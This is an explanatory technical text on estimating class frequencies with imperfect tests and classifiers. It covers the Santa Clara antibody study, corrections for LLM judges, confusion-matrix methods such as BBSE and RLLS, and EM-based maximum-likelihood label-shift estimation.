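A survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much can depend on a few false positives. On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) estimated in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. With a projected 100 deaths, this implied that the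 virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected. Other estimates at the time were between 0.5% and 1%.

The team had specificity data from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, of which two tested positive. At that rate (0.5%), about 17 of the 50 positives in the survey would be false. A false-positive rate of 1.5%, or six positives in 401, would account for all 50, and a test with that true rate would still produce two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. The preprint's confidence interval for the specificity went down to 98.3%, which would mean about 57 false positives, more than the total number of positives found. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog, argued within days that the true false-positive rate could easily be 1%, or perhaps even 2%.

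Two other steps raised the estimate. The sample had too few Hispanic and Asian residents, so the team reweighted it by sex, ethnicity and zip code before correcting for test errors. Reweighting almost doubled the rate, from 1.5% to 2.8%, and would have magnified false positives in the under-represented groups as much as true positives. The highest estimate, 4.2%, was also calculated with a specificity of 100%, which was based on only 30 samples.

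Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would bring their estimate under 1%, with an interval that included zero, but the intervals they reported were too narrow. CHANCE's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* describes how statisticians soon found errors in the calculations, separate from any problem with the reweighting.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted counts. With the original validation data, their 95% interval for the prevalence was 0% to 1.8%. The simpler methods described above also give intervals that start at or near zero for the same counts. The variance formula gives 0.2% to 2.1%, with 72% of the variance coming from the specificity, and the Lang–Reiczigel method gives 0% to 2.1%.

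The Stanford team then released a revised preprint with 13 sets of specificity data, with a total of 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. If the test has the same specificity everywhere, this larger sample rules out a prevalence of zero. Gelman obtained 0.7% to 1.9% on that assumption in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), an earlier version of the reanalysis. But the 13 sets varied more than they would if specificity were constant. One had no false positives in 1,102 samples and another had four in 150.

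Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a *hierarchical model*, in which each study has its own sensitivity and specificity and the data help determine how much these vary. With weak assumptions about the variation, the interval for the prevalence ran from 0% to 16%. The upper end was high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. When they also assumed that sensitivity and specificity vary only moderately between studies, the interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%.

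| Analysis of the unweighted sample | Assumption about the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gelman and Carpenter, first preprint's data | Same error rates everywhere | 0%–1.8% |
| Gelman's earlier version, revised data | Same error rates everywhere | 0.7%–1.9% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, revised data | Error rates may vary widely | 0%–16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, revised data | Error rates vary moderately | 0.1%–2.1% |

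If the sample represented the county, the last interval would correspond to roughly 2 to 42 times the confirmed cases. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible with the original claim but did not support it, because they were also compatible with an infection rate near zero. The criticism was that this survey could not distinguish a rate only slightly above zero from one of 1% or 2%. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, an opinion piece defending the Stanford team, called it absurd to suggest that all the positives might have been false, but nobody believed that the true rate was zero, since the county already had 956 confirmed cases.

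The team's journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), estimated prevalence at 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) for the unweighted sample and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.2%) after reweighting. It concluded that infection was "likely more widespread" than the case count indicated, a much weaker claim than the first preprint's. The unweighted interval is close to Gelman's result under constant error rates, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the validation studies can be pooled and how far to trust the weights.

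Bayesian methods still require such judgements. Gelman and Carpenter suggest replacing the reweighting with a model of how infection varies by age, sex, ethnicity and zip code. But *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) finds that this kind of adjustment can bias the prevalence estimate if the prior distributions are too weak.

### Language models as the imperfect test

Researchers now use the same correction when one language model, the judge, grades another's answers. The "condition" is a correct answer, so the judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it marks correct, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect. Lee and colleagues estimate both from answers that people have also graded, then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula with Lang–Reiczigel intervals.

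Their main simulation uses a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly, this judge passes 42% of its answers on average, which is 22 points too high. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers graded by people, the corrected estimate has an average error of about 0.4 points. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near 75% accuracy, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

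Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They treated the human votes as the truth, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated the win rates of six older models. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

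That loss of precision can outweigh the gain in accuracy. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge and set aside 10% of the human votes to measure its errors, the raw scores put the six models in exactly the right order in 86% of trials, compared with 46% for the corrected scores. When they set aside 40%, the corrected scores did better than the raw ones (75% against 61%). For a weaker judge, Gemini-3-Flash, correction helped even with 10% set aside, raising the share of trials with the right order from zero to 37%.

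A team with a fixed budget for human grading could also skip the judge and average the human grades. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate only if it is accurate enough, even when it can grade unlimited answers. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the corrected judge can be more precise when the true accuracy being estimated is between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

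The correction has another advantage when the new answers are better or worse on average than the human-graded ones, which is a form of label shift. *Prediction-powered inference*, a common alternative, measures the judge's average error on the human-graded answers and subtracts it from the new score. Suppose 25% of the human-graded answers are correct. The judge in the simulation passes 45% of them, so it overstates accuracy by 20 points. If 50% of the new answers are correct, the judge passes 60%, and subtracting 20 points gives 40%, which is 10 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 50%. Prediction-powered inference can be more precise when the two sets have the same accuracy, but the average error it subtracts depends on the share of correct answers.

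In principle, a team can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the two add up to nearly 100%, and that reusing them is valid only if they are the same for every model. A judge that prefers long answers, for example, may pass more wrong answers from a wordy model than from a terse one. In such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, which takes more human grading.

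The prevalence of a rare outcome is as hard to estimate with a classifier as it was in Santa Clara. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to find similar pairs of items in different reviewers' reports on the same scientific paper, and corrects the results for 65,704 pairs. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs. Their intervals allow for uncertainty in both error rates and for differences between papers. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so if the judge matches 5% of pairs, the true share of similar pairs could be nearly 5% or close to zero.

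## How does a confusion matrix recover the new class frequencies?

With two classes, every wrong prediction is for the other class, so the Rogan–Gladen formula needs just two error rates. With three or more, a model may often confuse some pairs of classes and never others, so the correction needs the whole confusion matrix. *Black-box shift estimation* (BBSE) sets up one equation per class and solves them together. Lipton and colleagues proposed it in 2018 along with their detection test, and learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used the same idea since the 1960s. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) still count confusion-matrix methods as one of the two dominant approaches, alongside maximum likelihood, which the next section covers.

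### The algorithm

BBSE has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out source data and build the joint confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of all source cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i.
2. Run the classifier on the target data and calculate the share of cases that receive each prediction. Call this vector μ.
3. Solve C w = μ for the importance weights w.
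4. Multiply each weight by the source prior of its class to get the target prior, q(y) = w(y) p(y).

Suppose a classifier recognises each of three classes 80% of the time and makes each possible error 10% of the time. On 3,000 held-out source cases, 1,000 from each class, it gives these counts:

| | True A | True B | True C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted B | 100 | 800 | 100 |
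| Predicted C | 100 | 100 | 800 |

Dividing by 3,000 gives the matrix C, with 0.267 on the diagonal and 0.033 elsewhere. If the true target priors are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the classifier predicts A for 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 52% of the target cases, B for 31% and C for 17%. Plain counting would therefore overstate class C by 7 percentage points. The first of BBSE's three equations is

0.267 w(A) + 0.033 w(B) + 0.033 w(C) = 0.52

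and the solution of all three is w = (1.8, 0.9, 0.3). Multiplying by the source priors of one third returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

There is a shortcut for this matrix because its diagonal entries are all 0.8 and its other entries are all 0.1. A class with prior q receives a share 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q of the predictions, so subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7 recovers q. The division by 0.7 corresponds to the division by sensitivity + specificity − 1 in the two-class formula.

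The soft version of BBSE replaces counts with average scores. The matrix entry in row i and column j is the sum of the scores for class i over the source cases of class j, divided by the total number of source cases. The vector μ becomes the average score vector in the target. The scores still don't need to be calibrated.

Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which works on the images themselves and has to invert a matrix with a row for every source case. They could not run kernel mean matching on more than about 8,000 images, and its error fell more slowly than BBSE's as the data grew.

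### How a weak classifier magnifies errors

Suppose instead that the classifier recognises each class only 40% of the time and mistakes it for each of the other two 30% of the time. A class with prior q receives a share 0.3 + 0.1q of the predictions, so the same target gives predicted shares of (0.36, 0.33, 0.31). With exact shares, the inversion still returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but it now divides by 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in a predicted share becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimated prior.

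Errors of that size are normal for the weak classifier. In a sample of 1,000 target cases, the share it predicts as A has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes 15 points in the estimate. With the 80% classifier, the estimate from the same sample has a standard error of 2.3 points. The weak classifier would need about 45 times as many target cases to match that, even if its confusion matrix were known exactly.

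The estimates can also be negative. If sampling error shifts the predicted shares to (0.37, 0.34, 0.29), the inversion gives (0.7, 0.4, −0.1). With the weak classifier and 1,000 target cases, class C gets a negative estimate in about a quarter of samples. With the 80% classifier, C's estimate would be negative only if its share of the predictions fell from 17% to below 10%, a drop of almost six standard errors. A negative estimate would then be a strong sign that something other than the priors had changed.

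Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before they retrain a classifier, since a negative weight would reward it for getting that class wrong. But setting the negative entry to zero in the estimated priors gives (0.7, 0.4, 0), which adds up to 1.1 instead of 1. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) replaces an impossible estimate with the nearest valid one, here (0.65, 0.35, 0). In the paper's three-class simulation, this reduced the error, mostly in small samples.

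A third option is to search only the valid sets of priors for the one whose implied predictions come closest to the observed ones. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) use this variant, called BBSE+, in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*. In the example it also gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), though with a less regular matrix the two answers can differ. Dussap and colleagues found BBSE+ slightly more accurate than BBSE, because BBSE often gave negative values for small classes. QuaPy, a software library from ISTI-CNR for estimating class frequencies, uses a search of this kind by default, and its documentation says that it "generally works better" than inversion.

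### What the error bound says

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated weights ŵ. With n source cases, m target cases and k classes, it holds with high probability that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × [ ‖w‖² (log n)/n + k (log m)/m ]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C.

**The smallest singular value.** The bound contains 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, so a larger σ is better, as with the detection test. σ is 0.233 for the classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.033 for the one with 40%, which makes the bound 49 times as large for the weaker classifier. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the share of the rarest source class.

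With three balanced source classes, ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift, from 3 if nothing has changed to 9 if every target case belongs to one class. In the example it is 4.14. The source term is multiplied by ‖w‖² because an error in a column of C affects the estimate in proportion to that class's weight. In the pneumonia clinic, where the weight was 62, ‖w‖² is over 3,800, and the classifier's sensitivity was estimated from only 100 ill patients.

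A larger number of classes, k, increases the target term directly. It also lowers σ, which is at most 1/k, but part of that effect comes from measuring error in the weights rather than the priors. With a balanced source, each target prior is its weight divided by k, so the effect through σ cancels when estimating priors with a classifier that is equally accurate on every class.

**The sample sizes.** The two terms add up, so the smaller sample limits the accuracy. Collecting more target cases reduces only the second term.

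The bound shows what the error depends on, but it is far too loose to use as a margin of error. It applies only when n exceeds 80 (log n)/σ², which requires about 14,000 source cases for the 80% classifier and about a million for the 40% one. With 20,000 cases in each sample and the constant from the proof, the bound on the distance between the 80% classifier's estimated weights and the true weights is 2.3, more than the length of the true weight vector (2.0). The actual distance would usually be a few hundredths.

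Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Dussap and colleagues prove a bound whose target term is smaller by a factor of √k. Their bound also penalises imbalance less, because a class that is rare in the source adds little to the bound if it is also rare in the target.

*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) obtains usable intervals for the class weights without inverting C. It calculates a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ, then keeps every non-negative weight vector w that satisfies C w = μ for some values inside those intervals. This amounts to two inequalities per predicted class. With every entry of C at its upper limit, C w must be at least the lower limit of μ, and with every entry at its lower limit, C w must be at most the upper limit of μ. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. Under label shift,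 the resulting intervals are valid at any sample size.

An earlier method ran the usual elimination steps on intervals instead of numbers, and the intervals widened at each step. In synthetic tests with 200 or more classes, its intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide as those of Li and colleagues.

Ignoring the uncertainty affects anything that uses the weights. Li and colleagues built prediction sets, which list possible classes for each case and should include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target cases, sets based on BBSE's point estimate fell clearly short of 90%, although the estimate was unbiased. In tests on news articles with much larger samples, the sets still fell short when the shift was extreme.

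### Classes that the model cannot tell apart

A classifier can be accurate overall and still have a nearly singular confusion matrix. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, simulate a model that recognises class A 96% of the time but barely distinguishes B from C. It assigns members of B and C to the correct class 50% of the time and to the other of the two 48% of the time. The target priors are again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with 500 source cases and 500 target cases.

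On average, the model predicts B for 105 target cases and C for 103. That difference of two cases is the only evidence that B is three times as common as C, and chance alone moves it by about 14. If the counts were 100 and 108, inverting the matrix would give estimates of −20% for B and 60% for C. The matrix is no more certain, because with about 167 source cases per class, the 50% and 48% figures have a standard error of about 4 points. BBSE did return negative values in the simulation. Only the combined share of B and C, 40%, was recoverable.

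There are several remedies:

- *Soft outputs* may separate classes that hard predictions do not, as when a model never ranks a rare class first.
- *Merging classes* gives up on the separate shares of B and C and estimates their total. This is safe here because the model mistakes both for A equally often (2% of the time). If it mistook B for A much more often than C, the error rate of the merged class would depend on the mix of B and C, which may have changed.
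- *The pseudo-inverse* gives an answer even for a singular matrix by choosing the smallest solution that fits. If the model could not distinguish B from C at all, this would put both at 20% in the example. The even split comes from the method, not from the data. For a matrix that is only nearly singular, the pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse, so it helps only if the analyst also discards the smallest singular values.

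With four classes, the soft confusion matrix may not be invertible even if each class's score is higher, on average, for its own members than for those of any other class. Lipton and colleagues say this condition guarantees invertibility, which is true for three classes but not for four. Suppose the average scores are (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25) for members of the first class, (0.10, 0.40, 0.25, 0.25) for the second, (0.25, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10) for the third and (0.25, 0.25, 0.10, 0.40) for the fourth. These scores meet the condition, but an even mix of the first two classes and an even mix of the last two both average 0.25 on every score, so the matrix is not invertible. Computing the smallest singular value is therefore safer than inspecting the diagonal.

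Software also needs a fallback for when the confusion matrix cannot be inverted reliably. Lipton and colleagues' algorithm assumes no shift, setting every weight to 1, if the matrix's smallest singular value is below a chosen threshold. If no solution exists, QuaPy's inversion option simply counts the predicted labels, as if the classifier made no errors.

Ziegler and Czyż prefer a Bayesian model of the confusion matrix and the class frequencies in both datasets, which doesn't require inverting the matrix. In their simulation, it gave a narrow range for A's share and wide ranges for B's and C's. The joint distribution showed that one of those two shares could rise as the other fell, with their total staying near 40%. In most of their other tests, the model's point estimates were about as accurate as BBSE's, so its main advantage is showing which shares the data leave undetermined.

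### Pulling the estimate towards no change

BBSE solves its equations exactly, even when they contain more noise than information. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, propose a more cautious version called *regularized learning under label shift* (RLLS). It estimates the shift θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if the priors have not changed. In these terms, BBSE's equations become C θ = b, where b is the difference between the target and source shares of each prediction. RLLS chooses the θ that minimises

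‖C θ − b‖ + Δ ‖θ‖

The first term measures how badly θ fits the change in the predictions, and the second penalises large shifts. In the theory, Δ is an upper bound on the error in the measured matrix.

In the three-class examples, the penalty has no effect if Δ is below the smallest singular value, so RLLS gives the same answer as BBSE. If Δ is above that value, RLLS estimates no shift. With less regular matrices, the penalty shrinks the estimate gradually, and most strongly in the directions that the classifier measures worst. A cautious upper limit can easily be too large, which may be why Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got better estimates with a penalty a hundredth of the theoretical size. They recommend choosing the penalty by cross-validation, although this gives a much weaker guarantee.

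RLLS then shrinks the estimate a second time, using the weights 1 + λθ with λ between 0 and 1. Apart from the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, the bound on the retrained classifier's extra loss is

(1 − λ) × (size of the shift) + λ × (error in estimating the shift)

Ignoring the shift (λ = 0) therefore costs at most its size, and correcting for it fully (λ = 1) costs at most the estimation error. The bias pays for itself when the estimation error would be larger than the shift, which happens when the shift is small, the target sample is small or the classifier is weak. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to use the full weights:

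m ≥ 1 / [ S² (σ − 1/√n)² ]

where S is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. With 10,000 source cases and S equal to the shift in the three-class example, the threshold is about 18 target cases for the 80% classifier and 1,600 for the 40% one. The rule leaves out constants and logarithms, so the contrast between the two is more informative than either number.

The rule allows only λ = 0 or λ = 1, but partial correction sometimes worked best. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the source had 1,000 images, with five of the ten digits at 1% each, and the target was balanced. With very few target images, the classifier trained without weights was the most accurate. An intermediate λ was best with between 10 and 500 target images, and the full weights were best with more than 1,000. When the initial classifier was worse, more target images were needed before full correction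 was worthwhile.

RLLS outperformed BBSE throughout these experiments, and for large shifts with large target samples its error in the weights was about a tenth of the baselines'. But Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that training without weights sometimes beat both methods. They also say they cannot tell from these experiments how weighting affects real data, which usually violate the label shift assumption.

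### Why unlimited unlabelled data are not enough

For two classes, Vaz and colleagues put many of these methods into one formula, the *ratio estimator*. It uses any function g that turns an input into a number:

prevalence = (average g in the target − average g among source negatives) / (average g among source positives − average g among source negatives)

If g is a hard prediction of 0 or 1, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. If g is a soft score, it is the two-class form of soft BBSE. Suppose the average score is 0.20 for ill patients and 0.01 for healthy ones, and no score reaches 0.5. The hard predictions are then all negative and contain no information, but an average score of 0.029 on the target data gives a prevalence of (0.029 − 0.01)/(0.20 − 0.01) = 0.019/0.19, or 10%.

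A good g has averages that are far apart in the two classes and varies little within each. On five datasets with 300 labelled cases each, soft scores gave more accurate estimates than hard predictions in nearly every comparison. The method needs a weaker assumption than full label shift, because only the distribution of g within each class has to stay the same. A change limited to features that g does not use therefore does not affect the estimates.

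Vaz and colleagues also prove that, under label shift, no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than the larger of 1/n and 1/m, where n is the number of labelled cases and m the number of unlabelled ones. The ratio estimator achieves this rate as long as analysts replace values below 0% or above 100% with the nearest limit. Without that step, a denominator close to zero can make the variance infinite. The rate is slightly better than the one in Lipton and colleagues' bound, which has extra logarithmic factors but covers any number of classes.

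As with the screening test, more unlabelled cases cannot make up for too few labelled ones. Suppose a score averages 0.7 among positives and 0.3 among negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both classes. Half of the source cases are positive, and the true target prevalence is 30%. The large-sample formula of Vaz and colleagues then gives these standard errors:

| Labelled source cases | Unlabelled target cases | Standard error (percentage points) |
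|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 3.1 |
| 300 | unlimited | 3.1 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 |

With unlimited target data, the average target score would be exactly 0.42. But ordinary sampling error could still make the 150 labelled negatives average 0.28 instead of 0.30, and the estimate would then still be 33%.

Labelling a few target cases can make the estimate more accurate. Vaz and colleagues combine the ratio estimate with the share of positives among 10 to 50 labelled target cases, giving more weight to whichever estimate has the smaller expected error. When the two are about equally accurate, combining them cuts the error by roughly 30%.

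Labelled source cases also limit how accurately the target cases can be classified. *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem in non-parametric settings* (2020) proves that, once there are enough unlabelled target cases, the remaining error depends on the labelled source data, and each labelled source case is as informative as a labelled target case. If label shift holds and labels are expensive in the target population, a team can therefore collect them in the source instead.

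## How does maximum likelihood estimate the new class frequencies?

*Maximum likelihood label shift estimation* (MLLS) finds the class priors that would make the observed target inputs most probable. It uses the full vector of scores for every case, whereas hard BBSE treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same prediction and soft BBSE uses only the average scores.

### Removing the density of the inputs

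Under label shift, the target inputs come from a mixture of the source classes, so an input x has the density

q(x) = Σᵧ p(x | y) q(y)

The *likelihood* of a set of priors is the product of these densities over all m target cases. For X-rays, nobody can write down p(x | y), which would describe every image that a pneumonia patient might produce. But Bayes' rule gives an equivalent expression:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

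Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ) + Σᵢ log Σᵧ p(y | xᵢ) q(y)/p(y)

The unknown density p(x) now appears only in the first sum, which is the same for every candidate set of priors and so doesn't affect which set maximizes the likelihood. The second sum is the MLLS objective, which can be computed from just the classifier's soft predictions p(y | x) and the source priors p(y). Twice its maximum is the statistic of the likelihood-ratio test for label shift. The estimate depends on calibration in the same way as that test.

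### The EM algorithm

With more than two classes there is generally no formula for the maximum. Saerens and colleagues find it with the *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm, a general method for problems with missing data. Here the missing data are the target labels. If the new priors were known, Bayes' rule would give the class probabilities of each case, and if those were known, their average would give the new priors. EM alternates between the two:

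1. Start with the source priors as the current guess for q(y).
2. For each target case, multiply the probability of each class by q(y)/p(y).
3. Rescale each case's probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Average the results over all target cases to get the next guess.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose half of the source cases are positive, and a classifier gives 30 target cases a score of 0.9 and the other 70 a score of 0.1. In the first round, both weights are 1, so the new guess is the average score, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. In the second round, the weights are 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 for the positive class and 0.66/0.5 = 1.32 for the negative class. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.612/(0.612 + 0.132) = 0.823, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.054, and their average over the 100 cases is 0.285.

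| Round | Current guess | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.823 | 0.054 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 0.782 | 0.042 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 0.764 | 0.038 | 0.256 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.036 | 0.250 |

The first guess, 34%, would be correct under covariate shift. The later rounds replace it with the label-shift estimate of 25%. They also produce corrected probabilities for individual cases, which a later section uses for decisions.

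With two classes, it is also possible to solve for the maximum directly. The objective in the example is, apart from a constant,

30 log(0.2 + 1.6q) + 70 log(1.8 − 1.6q)

and its slope is zero at q = 0.25. Tasche's *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that this is more efficient than EM. For the general case, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports experiments in which EM converged faster than gradient ascent and gave similar results.

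### Comparison with the confusion matrix

The confusion matrix gives the same answer in this example. If the scores are correct, they must average 0.5 in the source, so half of the source cases score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 90%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 25%.

The two methods agree because this classifier produces only two different scores, so converting them to hard predictions loses no information. Converting more varied scores does lose information. Garg and colleagues show that BBSE is roughly equivalent to running MLLS after replacing each case's scores with the class frequencies among source cases that received the same prediction. They attribute BBSE's larger errors to this loss of detail.

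For example, suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.99, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01, each to a quarter of the source cases, and all four scores are correct probabilities. With unlimited source data, 1,000 target cases and a true target prevalence of 25%, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 2.6 percentage points for hard BBSE, 2.1 for soft BBSE and 2.0 for maximum likelihood. Hard BBSE would need about 70% more target cases to match maximum likelihood.

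Maximum likelihood also works under one kind of change that violates label shift. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* points out that EM finds the true prevalence even if the inputs within each class change, as long as the ratio p(x | positive)/p(x | negative) stays the same for every input. In the four-score example, suppose the ambiguous scores of 0.6 and 0.4 rise from 50% to 80% of each class, while the mix of 0.6s and 0.4s within each class stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity both fall from 79.5% to 67.8%. With a true prevalence of 25%, hard BBSE would estimate 35% because it uses the old error rates. Maximum likelihood would still give 25%, because each score provides the same evidence about the class as before.

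Saerens and colleagues found EM more accurate than the confusion matrix in most of their experiments. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes and applied them to three medical datasets in which the true share of one class was 20%.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

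The comparison was probably unfair to the confusion-matrix method, because the matrix was measured on the training data instead of held-out cases. The matrix would therefore understate the network's errors, and the method would correct too little for them.

### Concavity and uniqueness

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a set of priors that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that this cannot happen, because the objective is *concave*, meaning that it never curves upwards. Each of its terms is the logarithm of a weighted sum of the priors, which is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. If the objective had a lower peak and a higher one, it would have to dip and rise again on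 the straight line between them, which a concave function cannot do.

EM therefore reaches the global maximum if every class starts above zero. A class that starts at zero stays there, since each round multiplies its current share by some factor. The estimates also cannot be negative. If only 5 of the 100 cases in the first example had scored 0.9, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give −6.25%, while EM would approach zero.

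Because the objective is concave, any local maximum is also a global one, but more than one estimate may reach it. Suppose classes B and C are equally common in the source and the model always gives them equal scores. The objective then depends only on their combined share. Each round of EM multiplies both shares by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. If the starting guess has equal shares of B and C, the final estimate will too, whatever the true shares are. BBSE would reveal the problem because its matrix inversion would fail, but EM converges without any warning.

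Garg and colleagues prove that, with a canonically calibrated classifier and unlimited target data, MLLS has a unique answer if the soft confusion matrix is invertible, which is the same condition that soft BBSE needs. For such a classifier, the entry in row i and column j of the matrix is the average, over the source cases, of the score for class i times the score for class j, so a team can check the condition without labels.

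### Which source prior to use

The objective divides by the source priors p(y), which can be estimated in two ways. Saerens and colleagues count the labels in the source data. Alexandari and colleagues average the model's predicted probabilities over held-out source data. The two estimates agree if the probabilities are right on average, but many neural networks systematically overpredict some classes.

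Alexandari and colleagues prove that, when the population has not changed and there is enough data, EM leaves the source priors unchanged only if they equal the classifier's average predictions. The first round of EM always gives the average prediction in the target, which in an unchanged population is also the average prediction in the source. EM therefore stays at the source priors if they equal this average and moves away from them otherwise.

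For example, suppose half of the source cases are positive, but the model gives 60% of all cases a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1, so the average score is 0.58. The target population is identical to the source. If the analyst uses the label frequency of 0.5 as the source prior, the first round of EM gives 0.58 and later rounds converge to 0.625, so the positive class appears to have grown by a quarter. If the analyst uses the average score of 0.58 as the prior instead, EM stays at 0.58. The importance weight is then 0.58/0.58 = 1, which correctly indicates no change, and multiplying it by the label frequency gives the true share of 50%.

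The guarantee applies only when nothing has changed, and experiments with real shifts have given mixed results on which choice is better. Alexandari and colleagues got poor results from counted labels unless they first corrected the model's bias towards particular classes. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024), in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, tried both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging the predictions reduced the mean squared error in the weights by 7% to 17% when the source classes were balanced, but made it two to three times as large when they were highly imbalanced. The error probably grew because the model rarely predicts the rare classes, so calculating their weights means dividing by a very small number. Zhang and colleagues also got better weights by dividing the estimated target frequencies by counted label frequencies, particularly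 when the model was poorly calibrated.

### Adding a prior on the frequencies

With 100 classes, a target sample of 500 cases has an average of only five per class. Maximum likelihood may then estimate a rare class's share as zero just because none of the cases clearly belongs to it. One remedy is a *Dirichlet prior*, a probability distribution over possible sets of class frequencies. It has a parameter α for each class and works as if the analyst had added α − 1 imaginary labelled cases of that class to the target sample. Setting every α to 1 gives the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate.

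Sun, Ebrahimi and Murphy (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, used such a prior because their labels combined each class with a second attribute, which greatly increased the number of frequencies to estimate. Ye and colleagues developed the idea for large image datasets under the name *maximum a posteriori label shift* (MAPLS). It changes only the averaging step of EM. If α is the same for all k classes, the next guess is

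λ × (average corrected probability) + (1 − λ) × 1/k

where λ = m/(m + k(α − 1)). Each round therefore pulls the estimate towards equal class frequencies. Adding ten imaginary cases of each class to the example with 100 target cases gives λ = 0.83 and raises the estimate from 25% to 31%. A single weighted average of 25% and 50% would give only 29%. The pull is stronger than that because the imaginary cases come with labels, so each one carries more information about the frequencies than a real, unlabelled case.

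The prior introduces bias but makes the estimate less sensitive to chance. Ye and colleagues prove that the estimate is unique if every α is greater than 1. If the model cannot distinguish two classes, though, the prior splits their combined share equally between them.

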